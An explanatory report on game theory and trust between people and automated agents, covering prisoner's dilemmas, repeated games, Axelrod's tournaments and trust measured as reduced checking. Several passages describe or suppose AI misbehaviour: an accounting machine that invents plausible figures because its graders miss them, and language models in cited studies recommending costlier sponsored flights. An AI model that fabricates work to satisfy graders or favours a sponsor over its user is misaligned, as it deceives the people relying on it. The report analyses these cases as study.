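# Cooperation and defection between people and machines in repeated games

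## The game theory needed to describe trust between a person and a machine

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out its foundations in a 1944 book, and researchers have since applied it to markets, arms races and animal behaviour. It also applies to a person who relies on an automated agent, such as a program that writes software or keeps accounts with little supervision. The person saves time by not checking the agent's work but risks accepting bad work. Depending on the measure that guides its behaviour, the agent may do better by doing the job well or by only appearing to.

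### One job, two players

Suppose a person, the operator, gives an automated agent, the machine, a set of accounts to reconcile every week. These two *players* each have two *actions*. The machine can do the work properly, tracing every mismatch to its source, or cut corners by filling the gaps with plausible figures. The operator can accept the accounts without checking them or withhold reliance. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. An operator who accepts gives up a credit, which the machine can spend on computing time. An operator who withholds reliance keeps the credit and can still use the good parts of the draft.

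A *payoff* is a number used to rank how good an outcome is for one player. When we assign payoffs to a machine, we assume only that its behaviour tends towards outcomes with higher numbers, whatever the cause. Each cell below lists the operator's payoff first.

| | Machine does the work properly | Machine cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Operator withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

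Here, a player cooperates by accepting or working properly and defects by withholding or cutting corners. Any game of this shape has four payoffs. T (temptation, here 5) goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, R (reward, 3) to each player when both cooperate, P (punishment, 1) to each when both defect, and S (the "sucker's" payoff, 0) to a player who cooperates with a defector. When T > R > P > S, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

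If the operator accepts, the machine gets 3 for proper work and 5 for cutting corners. If the operator withholds, the machine gets 0 for proper work and 1 for cutting corners. Either way, cutting corners is the machine's *best response*, the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. An action that is the best response to everything the other player might do is *dominant*. Withholding is likewise dominant for the operator, who gets 5 rather than 3 by withholding if the machine has worked properly, and 1 rather than 0 if it hasn't. So both players defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if the machine had worked properly and the operator had accepted.

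Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions in which neither player can gain by changing their own action alone. In each of the other three cells, at least one player can gain by defecting. When both cooperate, either player can go from 3 to 5, and when only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs, and that only the order of the numbers matters.

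Many real operators have less to gain from withholding than this one. Suppose the credit is trivial to the operator and the draft is little help to someone who plans to redo the accounts by hand, so that the operator's payoff from withholding from good work is 2 instead of 5. The operator now prefers to accept proper work and withhold only from shoddy work, and so has no dominant action. The machine's payoffs are unchanged, so an operator who knows them can predict that it will cut corners and will therefore withhold. Both get 1 again, even though only the machine now gains by defecting when the other player cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calling this a "common knowledge" dilemma, because the reasoning now depends on one player knowing the other's payoffs and expecting the other to act on them.

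### Three neighbouring games

Small changes in the order of the payoffs, or in who moves first, produce games with quite different prospects.

In a *stag hunt*, R is the best payoff and S the worst, so a player should cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. For example, two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each, a hunter who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the partner does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, but a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either should hunt hares, because that guarantees 3 while hunting stag yields an average of 2.

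*Chicken* is named after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. An operator and a machine are playing chicken if one of them must make a tedious last check before the accounts go to the tax office, and each would rather leave it to the other. There are two equilibria, in each of which exactly one of them does the check, but there is a danger that neither will.

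In a *trust game*, the players move in turn. The operator first decides whether to rely on the machine. If the operator does, the machine decides whether to honour or exploit that trust. In a common laboratory version, the first player has, say, $10 and can keep it or pass it to the second player. The experimenter triples the money if it is passed, and the second player can send back $20 of the $30 or nothing. A second player who cares only about money sends back nothing, so a first player who foresees this keeps the $10. The first player then has $10 and the second has nothing, whereas they would have had $20 and $10 if the first had passed the money and the second had sent back $20.

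The philosopher David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century, using two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever helps first can't be sure the other will return it, so they harvest alone and both lose crops. Because the players move in order, trust refers to the first player's choice to rely on the second without checking, while the second player can only prove worthy of that trust or not.

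### Two meanings of "cooperative"

Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements and non-cooperative if they can't, however friendly the players are. A buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one are in a cooperative game if a court will enforce their contract, while two close allies with no court above them are in a non-cooperative game. In everyday speech, a cooperative game is one in which the players have the same interests, like a board game that everybody wins or loses together.

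The prisoner's dilemma is non-cooperative in the technical sense, meaning that the players can't make enforceable agreements, even though one of its actions is called "cooperate". If the operator and the machine could sign an enforceable contract to accept and to work properly, they could agree on 3 each. A promise without enforcement isn't enough, because each would still gain by breaking it. *War and Peace*, Aumann's (2005) Nobel lecture in economics, explains that players can reach outcomes like 3, 3 by agreement when contracts are enforceable, but not in a single play without such contracts. Aumann's own contribution was to show how far repetition can substitute for enforcement.

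### What repetition adds

The operator has accounts to reconcile every week, so a player who defects this week can be punished next week. Whether that threat deters defection depends on how the relationship ends. Suppose both players know that there will be exactly fifty weeks. In week fifty there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Nothing they do in week forty-nine can change that, so both defect then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier week, back to week one.

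The conclusion follows from its assumptions but describes people rather badly. In long games of known length, people behave much as they do in games with no set length, except in the last few rounds. The assumptions are strong. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, and must stay certain even after forty weeks of cooperation, which a rational player would never offer under these assumptions. If one player thinks there is a small chance that the other will reciprocate cooperation, that player can do better by cooperating until near the end.

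Theorists usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that after each round the same two players will meet again with a fixed probability, called the *continuation probability*. No round is then certain to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. When the continuation probability is near zero, the game is almost the same as a single round, and as it approaches one, future payoffs matter more. The sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order. Theorists normally require that twice R exceed T plus S, so that steady cooperation (3 and 3) earns each player more than taking turns at exploiting each other (5 and 0, an average of 2.5).

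A *strategy* in a repeated game is a complete plan for how to act in each round, whatever the other player has done so far. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. An operator who follows it accepts the first week's accounts, withholds in the week after any shoddy work, and accepts again once the machine has done a week's work properly. *Grim trigger* also begins by cooperating, but after a single defection by the other player it defects in every later round. It is simple enough that Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, could tell people in advance that the robots they were playing against used it.

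Against a grim-trigger operator, a machine that cuts corners gains 2 this week (5 instead of 3) but loses at least 2 in every later week (at most 1 instead of 3). Working properly is therefore better if the relationship is likely to last long enough. In that case, two grim-trigger strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which the operator accepts and the machine works properly every week without a contract.

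The general result is the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, well before it was established in print. If the players care enough about the future, an endlessly repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every average payoff they could jointly produce that gives each at least what that player could secure alone. In the accounts example, each player can secure 1 by always defecting. An average of 3 each is therefore possible in equilibrium, but so is 1 each, and so is nearly everything in between, including arrangements in which one side does most of the giving. Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely, and the theorem does not help predict which of these equilibria a particular operator and machine will reach.

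A threat also has to be believable. A Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out, so theorists also use a stricter test, under which every punishment must be a best response when it falls due. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1976, as Ariel Rubinstein did independently, that cooperation can pass this test too. They did so by having each player punish anyone who fails to punish. Aumann compares this to a driver who doesn't offer a policeman a bribe and a policeman who wouldn't take one, because each fears the other would report it. Grim trigger passes the test in the prisoner's dilemma, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by changing alone. Tit-for-tat generally fails it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each, when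 letting the accident pass would have kept them at 3.

### From RAND to Axelrod's tournaments

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play the same game a hundred times. The economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams could communicate only through their moves. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in pennies and favoured one side. Over the hundred rounds, constant defection, the equilibrium, would have earned one player nothing and the other $0.50. Constant cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65.

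According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, the disadvantaged player cooperated 68 times and the other player 78 times. Those counts and the earnings together imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. The disadvantaged player resented the unequal split and kept defecting to even it out. The other player retaliated on the next move and wrote "the stinker" in a running log of comments. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then one defected in round 99 and both in round 100.

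Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people play Nash equilibria, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. John Nash disagreed. He wrote to them that the players had played one large game with many moves, not a hundred separate games, so each could react to what the other had done. He also described the strategy now called grim trigger and observed that a pair of such strategies would be in equilibrium if the game had no fixed end, and nearly in equilibrium over a hundred rounds. Nash's objection has held up better than the original interpretation, though he too was struck by how much money the pair had failed to win.

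Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, added the prisoners later to make the game easy to follow for an audience of Stanford psychologists. In his story, two suspects are held in separate cells, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957.

Machines became players around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1980), reported a tournament in which experts, mostly game theorists, submitted computer programs to play the repeated game against each other. There were 14 entries, and tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received more than 60 programs, many from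 people who had studied the first tournament, and tit-for-tat won again. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the accounts example.

Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to a few simple properties. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and its behaviour is easy to predict. It never defects more often than its opponent, so it can at best tie in any single match. It won because it settled into steady cooperation with many of the other programs, which gave it a high average score.

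Tit-for-tat's success was partly luck. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code of the original entries and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant, which checks every 25 moves whether the opponent is playing at random or defecting heavily, won 31%, so a different draw in 1980 might well have made another program famous. Knight and colleagues also added newer strategies and found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat. In a 2005 tournament that followed Axelrod's rules closely, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. No strategy is best against every possible opponent. For example, unconditional defection does better than tit-for-tat against players who ignore the past, and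 unconditional cooperation is safe among players who all use grim trigger.

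## Whose payoffs the machine has, and which game they make

In the accounts example, the machine gets 5 for cutting corners and 3 for working properly. Those numbers could represent the earnings of the firm that built the machine, progress toward a goal the machine learned in training, or points a researcher assigned in an experiment. The choice matters because the same shoddy accounts can be a gain on one reading and a loss on another.

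### The firm, the training and the experimenter

Many machines act for a company with something to sell. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) describes a sales agent on a shop's website. The agent cooperates by recommending products that fit what the customer has told it, and defects by pushing more expensive products or extra warranties. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the agent, which saves the shop staff time, and defects by insisting on a human adviser. The agent's payoff is the shop's payoff. The customer can't tell whether the agent recommends a product because it suits them or because the shop has a deal with the manufacturer.

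Language models lean towards a company's interest when their instructions mention a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel assistants, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. Each model's background instructions said that the booking site had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. The model then advised a traveller choosing between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

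When the traveller asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average fell to 1.0%, although the booking site still had the same interest in selling the sponsored flight. The site's payoff is therefore a good guide to what it wants the machine to do, but is less reliable for predicting what the machine does once a customer asks for something else.

A firm's interest does not always conflict with the customer's. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a language-model platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising. Better answers make the advertising more valuable, because a model that can identify what a user needs can also match adverts to it. But users lose more when adverts spoil a good service, and they may trust the answers less if they suspect commercial influence. Suppose the shop makes 5 on a misleading sale but loses future custom worth 3. It nets 2, less than the 3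 it makes on an honest sale, so it has no reason to mislead. An analyst should count that lost custom only once, either by lowering T, as here, or by lowering the payoffs in later rounds of a repeated game.

Training can also leave a machine with a goal that nobody intended. Suppose a firm trains its accounting machine on marks from human graders, who notice missing figures more readily than invented ones. The trained machine may fill gaps with plausible figures, even though the firm loses customers who find out. Inventing figures would then have a high payoff for the machine and a low one for the firm. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have this sort of machine in mind when they argue that humans and powerful AIs face a prisoner's dilemma.

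There is some evidence that language models have goals in the sense this reading requires. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes tests in which models chose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently when the researchers varied the same comparison, and they less often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. A single utility function, which gives each outcome a number, also fitted their choices more closely. But these tests used described outcomes, and an operator needs to know what a model does with a set of accounts, which might be different. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on this work, still treats the existence of AI values and preferences as debatable.

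In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign the payoffs. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) prompted a language model with the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the number of rounds, which was 100, and a player's objective, which was to get as many points as possible, though the points affected nothing outside the game.

Experiments differ in who receives the machine's winnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions from more than 160 studies of people cooperating with machines. In some studies a person, known as a token player, collects whatever the machine earns. In others nobody collects it, or the experimenters don't say who does. The three researchers also compared such arrangements in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants showed much more concern for the machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they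 knew a human would receive the money than when they knew nobody would. A payoff table that lists only the amounts therefore omits something that affects how people play.

The source of the payoff also determines which penalties can work. An operator who cancels a subscription reduces the firm's payoff, but this does not affect a machine that follows the habits its graders rewarded unless the firm retrains it in response. Deducting points in an experiment will deter a language model only if its choices depend on the points. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021), a study of trust between humans and robots, allows a robot's payoff to be its own or that of its owners, manufacturers, designers or insurers.

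### The objection that a machine wants nothing

To defect is to gain at another player's expense, and a machine without desires seems to have nothing to gain. A faulty calculator gives wrong answers without betraying anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Kicking the rock only requires considering things like its mass and the slope of the ground. Kicking the person is harder, because they may see it coming and dodge or hit back. Similarly, a traveller can work out the danger of a bridge under a crumbling cliff by counting rockfalls, since the rockfalls don't depend on the traveller's plans. If a machine's mistakes are like rockfalls, the operator needs an error rate and doesn't need game theory.

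One reply is that game theory doesn't require desires. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility as a purely technical term, and many theorists now use it for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more likely. On this definition a bee, a firm or a country can be a player. An action counts as chosen if another action was available, even if nobody deliberated. A person who defects against a program that plays grim trigger loses all its later cooperation, even though the program wants nothing.

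Lehtinen (2011), however, argues in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that choices cannot define the payoffs in a game, and that it is misleading to suppose experiments could reveal them. One difficulty arises in a trust game when the operator never relies on the machine. The machine then never acts, so we cannot infer from its behaviour whether it would honour trust or exploit it. Yet the operator's caution makes sense only if the machine has payoffs in those untested outcomes.

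A weaker claim is enough for the reply, namely that payoffs are a hypothesis about what the machine's behaviour responds to. An operator can test this by changing the incentives, for example by announcing that someone will now check every entry above $1,000. If invented figures become rare above that line and stay common below it, the errors respond to the checking, and the operator should expect them to respond to the next rule as well. If the error rate stays the same on both sides of the line, the rockfall comparison is a good one, and the operator can decide how much to check from the error rate alone.

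The other reply is that somebody behind the machine usually wants something. Han and colleagues justify their use of game theory partly because designers give agents goals that may conflict with the user's. A shop that installs an upselling agent has let its customers down in the ordinary sense, much as it would by training its staff to upsell. Strictly, a customer who knew the agent's rule completely would be playing against the shop rather than the agent, and responding to the move the shop made when it chose the rule. This reply doesn't cover a machine whose training gave it a goal its maker never wanted. For such a machine, the case for using game theory has to rest on how consistently the machine behaves.

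### Sorting cases by the order of the payoffs

Once the payoffs are settled, two comparisons show which game a player is in. Comparing R with T gives the best response to a cooperator, and comparing S with P gives the best response to a defector. In all four games below, mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P).

| Game | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector |
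|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Cooperate (R > T) | Cooperate (S > P) |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate (R > T) | Defect (P > S) |
| Chicken | Defect (T > R) | Cooperate (S > P) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect (T > R) | Defect (P > S) |

*Shared interest.* A machine translates a manual for an operator who can't read the original. A publisher pays the machine's firm for each correct sentence, whether or not the operator uses the translation. The operator would rather have a careless translation than none. So the firm does better if the machine works carefully, and the operator does better using the translation, whatever the other does.

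In one example of a *stag hunt*, an operator can start labelling receipts, and the machine can switch to a faster method that reads the labels. Both do best if both change. But labelling is wasted effort if the machine keeps its old method, and the faster method fails without labels. Neither side can gain by exploiting the other, yet both may stick with the old way because it is safe.

A worker and a delivery robot play Chicken when they meet in a narrow warehouse aisle. Each gets through soonest if the other backs out, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. If both back out, each has an even chance of going first at the next attempt.

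Han and colleagues model the sales agent and its customer as players in a prisoner's dilemma, giving both the payoff order T > R > P > S. The shop might gain by upselling to a trusting customer. But the customer faces the same dilemma only if refusing an honest agent is better for them than using it. This could be true of a customer who takes the agent's good advice and then takes up a human adviser's time haggling over the price. Most customers would probably be happy to rely on an honest agent, in which case only the shop is tempted to defect.

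The two players' payoffs can therefore belong in different rows of the table. The operator who got only 2 by withholding from good accounts, for example, had the payoffs of a stag hunt, while the machine had those of a prisoner's dilemma. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls the prisoner's dilemma a strict social dilemma, because defecting is better for a player whatever the other does. Chicken and the stag hunt are partial dilemmas, in which defecting is better only against some of the other player's actions.

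In a *trust game*, the order of moves matters as well. An operator first decides whether to give a shopping machine a credit card. Without the card, the machine can do nothing. With it, the machine can buy what the operator asked for or favour shops that pay its maker a commission. The operator gains by lending the card to an honest machine and loses by lending it to a dishonest one, and only the maker is tempted to defect.

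### When a player counts the other's payoff

The order of the payoffs can change if a player also takes the other player's payoff into account. One experiment on repeated play used T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Suppose that a player with these payoffs acts on its own payoff plus *a* times the other's, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The arithmetic here is this report's own.

If both players cooperate, the weighted payoff is 30 + 30*a*. Defecting against a cooperator gives 37, because the other player gets 0. Cooperation therefore becomes the best response to cooperation when 30 + 30*a* reaches 37, at *a* = 7/30, or about 0.23. Against a defector, cooperating gives 37*a* and defecting gives 17 + 17*a*, which are equal at *a* = 17/20, or 0.85.

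| Weight *a* | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 37 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 37 | 25.5 | 18.5 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 37 | 32.3 | 33.3 |

If both players have the same weight, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma when the weight is below 0.23. Between 0.23 and 0.85 it is a stag hunt, and above 0.85 cooperation dominates. Within the stag hunt, cooperating becomes less risky as the weight rises. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect should defect if the weight is below 0.48 and cooperate if it is above.

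Other payoffs produce a different game at intermediate weights. With the payoffs from the accounts example (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperation becomes the best response to defection at a weight of 0.25, but the best response to cooperation only at about 0.67. Between those weights the game is chicken, so two players who each take some account of the other can still have to settle which of them should give way.

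This way of modelling altruism is standard. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a fraction of the players' total payoff to each player's own and look for the smallest fraction that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. For payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, that fraction is 7/23, which is equivalent to a weight of 7/30 on the other player's payoff. They also prove that simple formulas convert their version into three others from the literature.

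Willis and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring that cooperation be dominant, and they have players hand over part of what they actually receive. In the example above, each player would have to give the other about 46%. Their own prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, requires only a quarter, while their examples of chicken and the stag hunt require a third. The "strict" dilemma needs the least sharing of the three because the amount depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over many steps.

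Sharing payoffs and giving weight to the other player's payoff lead to the same choices but leave the players with different amounts. A player who only gives weight to the other's payoff when choosing gets 0 for cooperating with a defector. Under a binding agreement to share 46%, the same player would get 46% of the defector's 37, or 17, the same as for mutual defection.

Both methods need the two payoffs to be in the same unit. If someone multiplied all of the machine's payoffs by ten but not the operator's, the machine would rank its own outcomes as before, but it would need a weight ten times as large to make the same choices. Razin and Feigh note that because payoffs can be rescaled in this way, comparing them between players is difficult, perhaps impossible. A weight is easiest to interpret when both payoffs are sums of money.

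If only the machine has the weight, leaving aside how a designer would give it one, a selfish operator still gets more by defecting, whether the machine cooperates (37 rather than 30) or defects (17 rather than 0). The operator therefore defects in a single round. The machine's best response is to defect as well if its weight is below 0.85, and each then gets 17. Above 0.85, the machine cooperates and gets 0, while the operator gets 37. A weight of 0.8 would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium between two such machines, but a machine with that weight would still defect against a selfish operator. With the accounts payoffs, the operator could take advantage of any machine with a weight above 0.25.

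The result changes if the machine can see the operator's action before it acts and the operator knows the machine's weight. With a weight between 0.23 and 0.85, the machine copies the operator's action, so the operator gets 30 by cooperating or 17 by defecting, and cooperates. With a weight above 0.85, the machine cooperates regardless, so the operator defects and gets 37. The machine that gives less weight to the operator's payoff therefore gets 30 instead of 0, and the two players together get 60 instead of 37. The accounts payoffs have no such middle range, because with them the machine starts to cooperate with defectors at a lower weight than with cooperators.

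### Whether exploitation harms the machine

The operator who takes 37 and leaves the machine with 0 has exploited it in the game-theoretic sense. Whether this harms anyone depends on what the 0 stands for. If it is the firm's payoff, it might represent computing time nobody paid for, and the firm's owners bear the loss. If it is points in an experiment, nobody loses anything unless a token player was going to collect the winnings. People do seem to care who gets the money. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that participants deciding how much money to send to a machine were willing to share almost twice as much when a token player would collect it as when they had no information about who would get it.

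The harder case is a machine trained to pursue a goal of its own. With a weight of 0.9, its full payoff is 33.3 if it cooperates with an operator who defects, and 32.3 if it defects too. Cooperating is therefore the better choice by the measure that guides its behaviour, though it would have got 57 if the operator had also cooperated. If the machine has no interests, getting 33.3 instead of 57 doesn't harm it, just as losing a queen doesn't harm a chess program.

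The fact that a machine can be a player doesn't show that it has interests. Game theory requires only that players behave consistently, so it needs no assumption about their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a modeller can measure a country's welfare by its income per person, and an animal's by its expected evolutionary fitness. Neither measure shows that anything matters to the country or the animal. The consistent choices described in *Utility Engineering* are likewise a reason to treat large language models as players, but they don't establish whether an outcome can be good or bad for the models. Someone who thinks exploitation harms a machine needs separate evidence that it has interests.

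### Measuring when people will trust

The operator's payoffs are easier to interpret, and Razin and Feigh use them to give a testable definition of a trust game. They keep two of the usual conditions. The player who decides whether to trust must do worse if betrayed than by not trusting, and better if the trust is honoured. Game theorists normally add the condition that the other player must be tempted to betray. Razin and Feigh drop it, so their definition also covers games in which that player has nothing to gain from betrayal, such as a stag hunt.

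In one example, a driver decides whether to let a self-driving car take over. The payoffs include feelings such as regret. The driver gets 50 for trusting a car that works and −100 for trusting one that fails. Driving manually gives −50 if the driver has an accident the car would have avoided, and 30 if the car turns out to be faulty.

Razin and Feigh analyse these numbers with interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley published in 1959. The theory divides control over a player's payoffs into three parts, here on a scale where the largest payoff, −100, counts as −1:

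- The driver's own control is the average payoff from trusting minus the average from not trusting. It is −0.15, a slight inclination against trusting.
- The car's control is the driver's average payoff when the car works minus the average when it fails, which is 0.35.
- Joint control is the average when the two match (trusting a good car or refusing a bad one) minus the average when they don't, which is 1.15.

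The two conditions for a trust game hold exactly when the car's control and joint control are both positive and both larger than the absolute value of the driver's own control. What the driver stands to gain must depend more on the car than on the driver's choice alone, because a driver who can get the result without help has no need to trust. The operator in the original accounts example fails this test, because withholding from good work gives a payoff of 5 and accepting it gives only 3. The operator who gets 2 for withholding passes.

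Razin and Feigh then calculate a *trust index*, adapted from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. It is one half plus the player's own control divided by twice the other's control, so for the driver it is 0.5 − 0.15/0.70, or about 0.29. In a trust game it always lies between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, they describe trust as freely given. Below 0.5, the player leans against trusting, and the other side has to offer enough of a gain to overcome this. The index is not the chance that the car will work. A driver deciding by that chance would compare average payoffs and hand over if it exceeded 130/230, or about 57%.

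Razin and Feigh first tested the index on data from a competition to predict how people play. The data came from 116 business students who played 240 short games, with a new partner for each and without seeing each other's choices. The organisers paid them for one game picked at random. Razin and Feigh used the 106 games that met the two conditions, 47 to fit their models and 59 to check the predictions. They compared their measures with backward induction and with rules based on fairness, equality or kindness.

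Backward induction alone accounted for 75.3% of the variation in how often first players trusted, and 97.6% of the variation in how often second players honoured that trust. Models that used the interdependence measures predicted first players' choices better. The best of these models used only the trust index and a measure of how much the second player stood to gain by being trustworthy. The interdependence measures added little to predictions of second players' choices. In every game, if the first player declined to trust, the payoffs were the same whatever the second player would have done. This made the second player's control and joint control equal, so the data could not separate their effects.

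To get round this, Razin and Feigh wrote 34 everyday scenarios, some about trusting people and some about trusting machines. Participants decided, for example, whether to let a stranger watch their luggage, follow GPS directions, or take instructions from a robot during a fire. Each of 60 people recruited online read eight scenarios, half of them involving machines, along with a table of randomly generated payoffs. An algorithm made the other player's choices.

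Backward induction now accounted for only 55.6% of the variation in people's decisions to trust. Statistical classifiers that used the interdependence measures did much better, and one type fitted every decision correctly. That perfect score means little, because this type compares each case with stored cases and can simply reproduce its own data. The classifiers made considerably more errors when predicting decisions they had not seen, but they still beat most of the game-theoretic rules, which did little better than guessing. In the most readable model, the gain from joint control mattered most, followed by the other player's incentive to be trustworthy and then the trust index.

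Writing the scenarios also gave Razin and Feigh a reason to drop temptation from the definition. In 7 of the 34, the story implied that the trusted player would gain more by honouring trust than by betraying it. In such cases, people still have to decide whether to rely on a machine, because it might not be good enough even if it has no incentive to betray them.

The models fitted decisions about people and decisions about machines almost equally well, and Razin and Feigh conclude that one account of trust may cover both. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because most participants said they paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story that told them what kind of partner they had. Razin and Feigh also discuss earlier experiments in which people trusted strangers more than the payoffs justified, apparently because they felt they ought to show respect for the other person's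 character. If people feel no such duty towards a machine, they could still trust a person but not a robot when the payoffs are identical.

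## Trust as the decision not to check

Tit-for-tat requires knowing what the other player did in the last round. An operator who accepts a machine's accounts this week only if last week's were sound has to trace last week's entries back to receipts and invoices. An operator who traces every entry every week might as well do the accounts alone. The time, money or attention spent on checking therefore reduces the gain from using a machine. Some recent theory treats trust as a way to check less.

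### Trust, cooperation and adoption

Economists usually measure trust by how much money people will hand over in a trust game. In the best-known experiment, from 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave students $10 each and had 32 pairs play once, anonymously. The first player could pass any part of the $10 to the second, who received triple that amount and could return any part of it. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players passed something, and the average was $5.16.

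First players probably sent some of that money out of generosity. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes a later experiment in which the economist James Cox compared the usual game with one where the second player could not send anything back. First players passed $5.97 on average in the usual game and $3.63 in the other, so about three-fifths of the usual amount may not have depended on expecting a return.

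Fear of betrayal distorts the measure in the other direction. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser gave first players a choice between a sure payoff of 10 and relying on a second player, which paid 8 if the second player betrayed them and 15 if not. Anyone who cared only about the average payoff should have relied on the second player whenever the chance of getting 15 was above 2/7, or about 29%. When asked for the lowest chance they would accept, people gave a higher number if another person's choice decided the outcome than if a lottery did. A first player may therefore hold money back because betrayal would hurt, even if they think the partner is probably honest.

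The first players in 1995 also could not check on anybody before the game ended. Han and colleagues say that such a game measures willingness to take risks blindly. By contrast, the operator of the accounting machine can open a ledger every week or choose not to.

Deciding not to check a machine is separate from cooperating with it or adopting it. An operator who plays tit-for-tat with an honest machine for fifty weeks cooperates fifty times and checks fifty times. A firm can use a machine daily and still have a clerk redo every figure. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, point out that earlier game-theoretic models of AI regulation reduced users' trust to a single decision about whether to adopt a product. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, similarly criticize models that equate trust with cooperating. Under that definition,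 nobody can test the claim, often made, that trust increases cooperation.

### Reduced checking as a definition

Han and colleagues define trust as checking a partner less often once the partner has cooperated several times. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that trust spares people from considering every way someone might let them down. *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014) quotes a similar definition by the social theorist Jon Elster, who split trust into a decision to deal with somebody and a further one not to monitor them. An observer can see whether a player checks without knowing what the player thinks or feels, so the same measure works for an office manager and a language model.

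This definition is hard to apply because people also skip checks for reasons other than trust. An operator who stops tracing entries after three months of clean accounts fits it well. But another operator may never have traced an entry because the work is dull, and may even suspect that the machine invents figures. A third may be unable to read the ledger, or may have an employer who allows no time for checking.

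Perret and colleagues deal with part of this by counting a strategy as trust only if it reduces checking in response to good behaviour. Their model treats someone who cooperates without ever having checked as an unconditional cooperator. But an operator who checked at first, then stopped out of boredom just as the machine's record became convincing, could still be mistaken for one who trusts it. To tell boredom from trust, someone could show the operator an invented bad entry in the machine's record. An operator who had trusted the machine should go back to checking, while a bored one may not.

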